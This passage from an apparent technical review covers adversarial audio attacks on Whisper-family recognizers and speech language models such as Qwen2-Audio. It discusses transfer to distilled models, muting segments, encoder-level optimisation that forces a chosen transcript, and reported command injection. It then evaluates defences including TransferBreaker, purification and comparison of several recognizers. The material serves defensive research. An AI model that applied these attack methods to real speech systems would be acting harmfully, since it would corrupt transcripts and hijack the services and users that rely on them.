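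The outcome for turbo is harder to predict. In Nafez and colleagues' longest run, a single pass over about 1,000 hours of speech barely reduced a derivative's vulnerability. Turbo's extra training probably covered thousands of times as much audio, enough to change the encoder considerably if OpenAI didn't freeze it. One test would be to try perturbations from large-v3 on both turbo and distil-large-v3.5. The rises in WER would be easy to compare because the three models have similar clean WERs on LibriSpeech's easier test set (2.0%, 2.1% and 2.4%). Equal rises would suggest that the encoder kept its weaknesses through turbo's training. A much smaller rise for turbo would suggest that its encoder changed, though having two more decoder layers than distil-large-v3.5 might also help.

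A service can also run a distilled model alongside its teacher, using speculative decoding. The distilled model proposes several tokens, and the teacher keeps only those it would have generated itself. The transcript is identical to the teacher's, so a perturbation made on large-v2 has its full white-box effect. A perturbation that causes errors only in the distilled model slows the service without changing the text.

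### Muting segments and a shorter decoder

Muting segments should transfer to distilled models less reliably than untargeted perturbations do. The copied encoder turns the segment into the same vectors as the original model's encoder, but the end token's score also depends on the decoder. Large-v2 computes that score with 32 decoder layers, while its distilled version uses only two, both of which changed over 80,000 training updates.

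Distillation does little to preserve the response to such a segment. The student learns to match its teacher's probabilities on ordinary speech, where a transcript hardly ever ends before its first word, and not on 0.64 seconds of static. But the student still has the teacher's encoder and started from two of its decoder layers, so it seems more likely to be muted than another Whisper size, where the rate was 0%.

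Raina and colleagues have already shown how to compute a segment that mutes medium.en, so testing it on distil-medium.en would take only one round of transcription, with the segment played before speech. The experimenter should record the probability of the end token as well as the muting rate.

If the segment computed on large-v2 failed, testing it on students with different numbers of decoder layers could show where it stops working. Gandhi and colleagues trained versions of distil-large-v2 with 16, 8, 4 and 2 decoder layers and the full encoder, and one with half the encoder layers as well. The segment might mute the 16-layer version but fail on those with fewer decoder layers. If it failed on all of them, that would suggest that even moderate changes to the decoder are enough to break it.

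### From 80 to 128 frequency bands

The spectrogram in large-v3 has 128 bands instead of 80, and this changes which sounds can affect the model. At least a fifth of the directions in which the waveform can change have no first-order effect on the model's input, down from at least half with 80 bands.

If a perturbation moves a little energy between neighbouring frequencies within one of large-v2's wide bands, large-v2's input may barely change, while the narrower bands of large-v3 can capture the shift. A perturbation computed on large-v3 may therefore depend on details missing from large-v2's input. The opposite problem should be rarer, so the change of bands should hinder transfer from large-v3 to large-v2 more than transfer in the other direction.

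Even then, the loss may be modest. If a perturbation from large-v3 were spread evenly over 128 directions and large-v2 responded to 80 of them, it would keep $\sqrt{80/128}$, or 79%, of its amplitude. The retrained weights are probably a bigger obstacle. But perturbations transferred between Whisper tiny and base, which share no weights, so some transfer between large-v2 and large-v3 seems likely. Large-v3 was also trained on 4 million hours of audio transcribed by large-v2 and may have picked up some of its errors, though a transcript reveals little about which features of the sound produced it.

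To test this, one could compute perturbations on large-v2 and large-v3 at the same SNR and run each set on the other model. The WERs alone would not separate the effect of the number of bands from that of the weights, so it would help to also measure how far each perturbation moves the target's spectrogram, compared with a perturbation computed on the target itself. If large-v3's perturbations move large-v2's spectrogram about as far as large-v2's own do but cause far fewer errors, the number of bands is not the main reason they transfer poorly.

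### Speech language models

A speech language model takes a recording and a written instruction and answers in text. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen2-Audio, one of the best known. Qwen2-Audio uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3, merges the encoder's output vectors two at a time, and passes them to the language model Qwen-7B. It does not use Whisper's decoder, vocabulary or end token. It also had three further stages of training, which may have changed the encoder.

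An attacker can steer Qwen2-Audio through its encoder alone. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports universal perturbations that push the model towards a chosen text, computed without gradients from the language model. With each sample changed by at most 0.02, average success ranged from 72.8% to 92.6% across three tasks, which included injecting commands and activating the system without permission. The language model evidently did not correct the encoder's altered output. Gradients from OpenAI's released large-v3 might work less well if Qwen2-Audio's encoder has diverged from that model's.

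This success contrasts with Olivier and Raj's targeted attack, which failed to carry a sentence from an encoder with CTC decoding to a full model with the same encoder. Their attack optimized the text that the CTC layer wrote, so the encoder's vectors only had to fool that layer. An attacker can instead pull the vectors themselves towards those of a recording $x_t$ of the chosen sentence, for example by solving

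$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_j \lVert E(x^{(j)}+\delta)-E(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

If the match is close enough, any decoder that transcribes $x_t$ correctly should write the sentence. If so, chosen sentences should transfer from large-v2 to distil-large-v2 with this kind of attack. Running both types of targeted attack on large-v2 and playing the results to distil-large-v2 would test this.

Muting a speech language model takes a longer segment. Ma and colleagues computed segments directly on Qwen2-Audio and on Granite-Speech, an IBM model whose encoder doesn't come from Whisper. The table gives the share of LibriSpeech recordings that each segment muted, first when the model always took the most probable token and then with beam search.

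| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer segments to the models' size, since both are about nine times as large as Whisper medium. The shortest segment still raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 6.6% to 22.1% without beam search.

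These white-box results matter for the design of a transfer test. A direct attack with 0.64 seconds of audio never muted Qwen2-Audio, so if a Whisper segment of that length also failed, that would be little evidence about the shared encoder. A fairer test would be to compute a 3.2-second segment on large-v3 and play it to Qwen2-Audio. The segment would probably still fail, because it would be fitted to an end token that Qwen2-Audio doesn't have. For comparison, the same experiment could include a perturbation that pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their clean values, which has a better chance of working.

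## Defences against perturbations made on a public checkpoint

An organization can't repair the public checkpoint it started from, but it controls its own fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of the checkpoint's weaknesses in place, so the main defences change how the model is fine-tuned. Other defences clean the audio before transcription or compare the output of several recognizers.

### Standard adversarial fine-tuning

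Standard adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on recordings that currently make it fail. For each recording, the training program computes a perturbation against the model in its present state, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct transcript anyway. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training recordings. The goal is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Bigr].$$

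For small perturbations, this is roughly the same as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\rVert_1\bigr].$$

The second term sums the gradient's magnitude over all audio samples, so training has to lower the model's sensitivity to every possible change in the waveform. That makes sense if the attacker has the fine-tuned model's weights. If the attacker has only the public checkpoint it was trained from, much of this reduction is unnecessary, and it lowers accuracy on clean speech.

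A narrower version had already worked for image classifiers. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on perturbations computed on three or four fixed public models, then tested it against perturbations computed with 11 attack methods on 24 public models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it classified 62% of images correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 36% for the best classifier with standard adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 78%, compared with 80% for an undefended model and 63% with standard adversarial training. But Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, which is a strong assumption for Whisper because anyone can fine-tune it on a single graphics card.

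### Training on the parent's perturbations

TransferBreaker, the defence that Nafez and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to speech. Its first part computes each training perturbation $\delta_b$ on the frozen public parent. If $g_b$ is the parent's gradient, the derivative then minimizes approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \epsilon\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_b)\bigr].$$

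The second term now measures only how the derivative responds to the parent's perturbation. In the earlier toy example, the parent's gradient was $(3,-2,1)$ and its best perturbation was $(e,-e,e)$. A derivative with the gradient $(2,1,-1)$ would be immune to this perturbation, because the changes in its loss add up to $2e - e - e = 0$. Resisting the parent's perturbation is easier than achieving general robustness, but it doesn't remove weaknesses specific to the derivative. In this example, an attacker with the derivative's own weights could still raise its loss by $4e$.

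This part alone accounts for nearly all of the protection against the parent's perturbations. Across three recognizers (Whisper medium, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS-1B) and three languages, the average WER under attack was 27.3%, compared with 42.6% after standard adversarial fine-tuning. Doubling standard training to eight passes lowered the WER of Polish Whisper medium under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%, while four passes on the parent's perturbations gave 22.4%.

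The training perturbations are stronger than the test perturbations, at 7.9% of the speech's amplitude (an SNR of 22 dB) compared with 4.5%. Nafez and colleagues accept audible noise in training because no listener has to hear it, and the extra strength makes up for calculating the perturbations in 10 steps instead of 50.

### A penalty on the encoder's output

The second part of TransferBreaker acts on the encoder. Nafez and colleagues had noticed that recordings with more character errors under attack also tended to have encoder vectors further from their clean values. They therefore add a penalty

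$$R = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the derivative's encoder output, $h_b$ the frozen parent's, and $d$ the number of entries compared. The penalty is small if the derivative represents the perturbed recording much as its parent represents the clean one.

Using the parent's clean output as a fixed reference prevents the encoder from reaching a perfect score by giving the same output for every sound. The encoder could do this if the penalty compared the derivative's outputs for the perturbed and clean recordings and training could change both. Treating the derivative's clean output as a constant during each update also prevents this, and the researchers tried both methods. For Polish Whisper medium, with the other parts of the method in place, the WER under attack was 28.4% without a penalty, 26.6% with the derivative's clean output as the reference,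 and 24.2% with the parent's.

Comparing with the parent also discourages the encoder from changing much during fine-tuning, which might limit what the derivative can learn about its new domain. But the penalty had little effect on clean speech, lowering the WER of Polish Whisper medium from 12.8% to 12.0% and raising that of wav2vec 2.0 from 16.4% to 16.8%.

### Perturbations from mixed gradients

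The third part protects against attackers who train a similar model of their own. It computes some of the training perturbations from the gradients of both the parent and the current derivative. At step $k$ of $n$, the attack direction is

$$g = \Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma k}{n}\Bigr)\frac{g_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert_1} + \frac{\gamma k}{n}\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Dividing each gradient by its total magnitude prevents the larger one from dominating. In a ten-step calculation, the derivative model's gradient has a weight of 5% in the first step and 50% in the last. The resulting perturbation should work on both models, and such perturbations are the most likely to work on a third model with the same parent.

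For each training step, a random choice with equal odds decides whether $\delta$ is a parent perturbation or a mixed one. The complete loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(f_t(x),y) + 4\,L(f_t(x+\delta),y) + 2.5\,R.$$

Using both kinds at every step lowered the attacked WER of Polish Whisper medium by only another 0.4 points and nearly doubled the training time, from 20.8 to 40.5 hours.

### Protection and its price

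The table gives averages for the same 12 combinations of recognizer and language where ordinary fine-tuning failed badly. All the perturbations were made on the public parent models.

| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | Attacked WER | Clean CER | Attacked CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | 4.3% | 48.3% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% | 5.7% | 16.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 5.2% | 9.0% |

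The attack raises WER by 76 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 9 with TransferBreaker. TransferBreaker also works against stronger attacks. Nafez and colleagues tried seven others, including one with 1,000 steps and several designed for transfer. On Whisper medium, the strongest produced a WER of 26.0% in Polish and 25.3% in Portuguese, compared with 24.2% and 21.7% under the original attack.

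The defence raises WER on clean recordings by 2.5 points, which is about 15% more errors than after ordinary fine-tuning. Since it lowers WER on attacked recordings by about 65 points, it reduces the overall error rate only if at least one recording in 27 is attacked. Few transcription services are likely to see that many attacks. The defence makes more sense where one missed recording can do serious harm, as in moderation or compliance checks. The loss of accuracy may also be smaller on poor audio. On Polish speech compressed for mobile phones, the defended Whisper medium had a lower WER than the ordinarily fine-tuned version (15.6% compared with 17.8%).

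Training takes longer too, but transcription afterwards is no slower. One pass over 30 hours of Polish speech took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper medium, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 5.20 hours with TransferBreaker.

### Attackers who train a similar model

An attacker who knows the defence can apply it to the same public parent and compute perturbations on the resulting copy. Nafez and colleagues trained one such copy on audiobook recordings from Multilingual LibriSpeech. They trained another on the target's own training data, changing only the random seed. The table gives the WER of targets defended with TransferBreaker.

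| Source of the perturbation | Whisper medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Public parent | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Defended copy, other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Defended copy, same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

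All the sources in the table start from the same public weights, yet the amount of transfer varies, so common starting weights don't determine it. The table can't show how much transfer would remain without them. The parent is the weakest source because the target was trained to resist the parent's perturbations. Perturbations made on a copy with the same defence transfer better because the copy and the target share weaknesses that this training didn't remove.

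Having the target's private data gains an attacker only 4.4 to 4.5 points in each column, compared with 16 to 23 points for switching from the parent to a copy trained on other data. Keeping the training data secret therefore offers little protection, at least when the attacker can find other read speech in the same language. The four differences are remarkably similar for models that the researchers trained only once, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Data that differ more from the target's, such as phone calls, might make a worse copy.

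The larger gain could come from the copy's defence or from its extra training on Polish or Portuguese, since the copy differs from the parent in both. Testing perturbations made on a derivative fine-tuned on audiobooks without any defence would separate the two causes. If these perturbations did little more damage than the parent's, the larger gain would be due to the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

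The last 8 to 9 points are the gap between a target and a copy that differs only in the randomness of training. This gap is small compared with the result for DeepSpeech, where attacks completely failed to transfer between models that differed only in the seed. However, those attacks were targeted, and here the seed affects only fine-tuning, which starts from the same weights in both models.

Mixed gradients provide most of the protection against copies, as the results for Polish Whisper medium show. The last column uses the copy trained on other data.

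| Training | Clean | Attack from parent | Attack from copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent perturbations only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| With the encoder penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% |
| With mixed gradients | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| All three parts | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The mixed gradients add 12 points against a more capable attacker but reduce protection somewhat against the simpler attack, which uses only the public parent. An organization worried only about the simpler attack would do better without them.

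Against copies, the full TransferBreaker method is hardly better than standard adversarial fine-tuning. Over six combinations of recognizer and language, WER averaged 43.1% with TransferBreaker and 45.0% with the standard method, a difference that a second training run might change. The attacker also needs no more computing time than the defender, about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card for Whisper medium. So TransferBreaker's main advantage is against attackers who use the public checkpoint as it is. But even a direct attack on the defended Polish Whisper medium does less damage (57.5% WER) than the parent's perturbations do to the undefended one (86.7%).

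### Cleaning the audio first

A service could also leave its model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the recording. Nafez and colleagues tested two such methods on fine-tuned versions of Whisper medium. The first, CleanUNet, is a network trained to remove ordinary noise from speech. The second, diffusion purification, adds random noise to the recording to drown out the perturbation, then uses a generative model to reconstruct clean speech.

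| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purification | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Purification removes much of the perturbation's effect. In Portuguese, the attack raises WER by 25 points with purification, compared with 27 points after standard adversarial fine-tuning. But purification more than doubles the error rate on clean speech, presumably because the reconstruction loses details that Whisper needs. CleanUNet, by contrast, preserves the speech but leaves most of the perturbation's effect.

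Purification did better on English in tests by Liao and colleagues. The purifier AudioPure cut the WER of Whisper small under projected gradient descent from 61.1% to 8.4%, and raised its WER on clean audio only from 4.8% to 6.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the attack, and the WER after purification was still 42.4% when the attack used variance tuning.

These figures probably overstate how well both kinds of cleaning work, because the attackers computed their perturbations without accounting for the cleaning step. An attacker who knows which method a service uses may be able to include it in the calculation. Nafez and colleagues note that attacks adapted in this way often defeat such defences.

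### Attacks outside the training range

A defence trained on added noise may not help against other kinds of change. Liao and colleagues tested four forms of adversarial training on Whisper small with English speech. Most perturbations added to the waveform then produced WERs of only 6% to 17%, compared with just under 6% on clean audio, though variance tuning still raised the WER to between 30% and 39%. Their own feature-vocoder attack, which resynthesizes the speech instead of adding noise to it, produced WERs of 67% to 71%, compared with 75% on the undefended model. Filtering and purification didn't stop it either.

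They did not test TransferBreaker, but its training perturbations are also added noise of limited amplitude, so it may well have the same gap. The encoder penalty could help if resynthesized speech shifts the encoder's output in similar directions, though its training doesn't ensure this. Adding resynthesized recordings to the training set would be more direct. Liao and colleagues needed roughly ten seconds for each recording, so 10,000 recordings would take about 28 hours, and a defender would need a shorter version of the attack.

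Muting segments were much easier to stop. A segment computed on undefended Whisper small gave that model a WER of 99.5%, but the four adversarially trained versions stayed at about 6%. A simple filter that removes high frequencies reduced the WER to 7.5%. These results suggest that muting segments are fragile. The test on the adversarially trained versions is the closest available check on whether a muting segment transfers from a public model to a further-trained version. All four versions had a defence, though, so it is still unknown whether ordinary fine-tuning would break a segment.

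### Comparing several recognizers

Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing each recording with several different models as a possible defence against muting. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) had already described a system that does this in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. They took the idea from safety-critical software, where separate teams write the same program so that one team's mistake is unlikely to appear in every version.

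Zeng and colleagues' system runs the main recognizer alongside one or more others. It converts each transcript to a phonetic code so that words that sound the same but are spelled differently still match. It then scores how similar the main transcript is to each of the others, and a small classifier uses these scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial. They report an accuracy of 99.88%, mainly for targeted attacks on older recognizers. The attacker's chosen phrases hardly ever transferred between those recognizers.

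They also prepared for attacks that do transfer. The classifier's only input is similarity scores, so they could train it on invented scores that represent several recognizers producing the attacker's text. This works as long as at least one recognizer produces a different text.

Evading a comparison of two recognizers' transcripts is much harder than causing errors. A perturbation that ruins both transcripts will usually ruin them in different ways, and the disagreement reveals the attack. To stay hidden, the attacker must make both recognizers write the same wrong text, so the relevant evidence is mostly about targeted transfer. That evidence favors the defence when the recognizers are unrelated. Pairing wav2vec 2.0 with HuBERT would be riskier, because attacks that force a chosen sentence have transferred between self-supervised models with up to 80% accuracy.

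Two Whisper models may also be a poor pair, because they were trained on the same subtitles and might both output the same stock phrase when they can't recognize the speech. A distilled model and its teacher also share an encoder. Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer seem a better pair, since ordinary perturbations transferred poorly between them in both directions. The second transcript might then even replace the damaged one. Such a replacement is less likely to work under the feature-vocoder attack, which raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer to 42%, but two transcripts with so many errors would probably still differ.

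Voting that relies on a single model gives little protection. Liao and colleagues tested a voting method that they class as input preprocessing, so it presumably combines transcripts of altered copies of the recording. Under an attack with momentum, it reduced Whisper small's WER only from 77.7% to 76.1%.

Raina and colleagues object that the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of models and that deployed systems rarely use more than one. The first objection is weaker if the second recognizer only has to check the first. Running wav2vec 2.0 XLSR alongside Whisper medium adds only about 40% more parameters, and a service could limit the check to recordings where an undetected failure would matter.

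False alarms may be the bigger problem. Suppose one recording in 10,000 carries an attack and the system misjudges 0.12% of both clean and attacked recordings, as an accuracy of 99.88% would suggest. Among a million recordings, it would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 1,200 harmless recordings. The actual false alarm rate could be higher on accented or noisy speech, where good recognizers disagree even without an attack.

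An attacker who knows both public parent models can compute one perturbation against them together. Causing errors in both fine-tuned models this way may not be difficult, but making them produce the same false transcript would require a targeted attack that still works after each parent has been fine-tuned separately.
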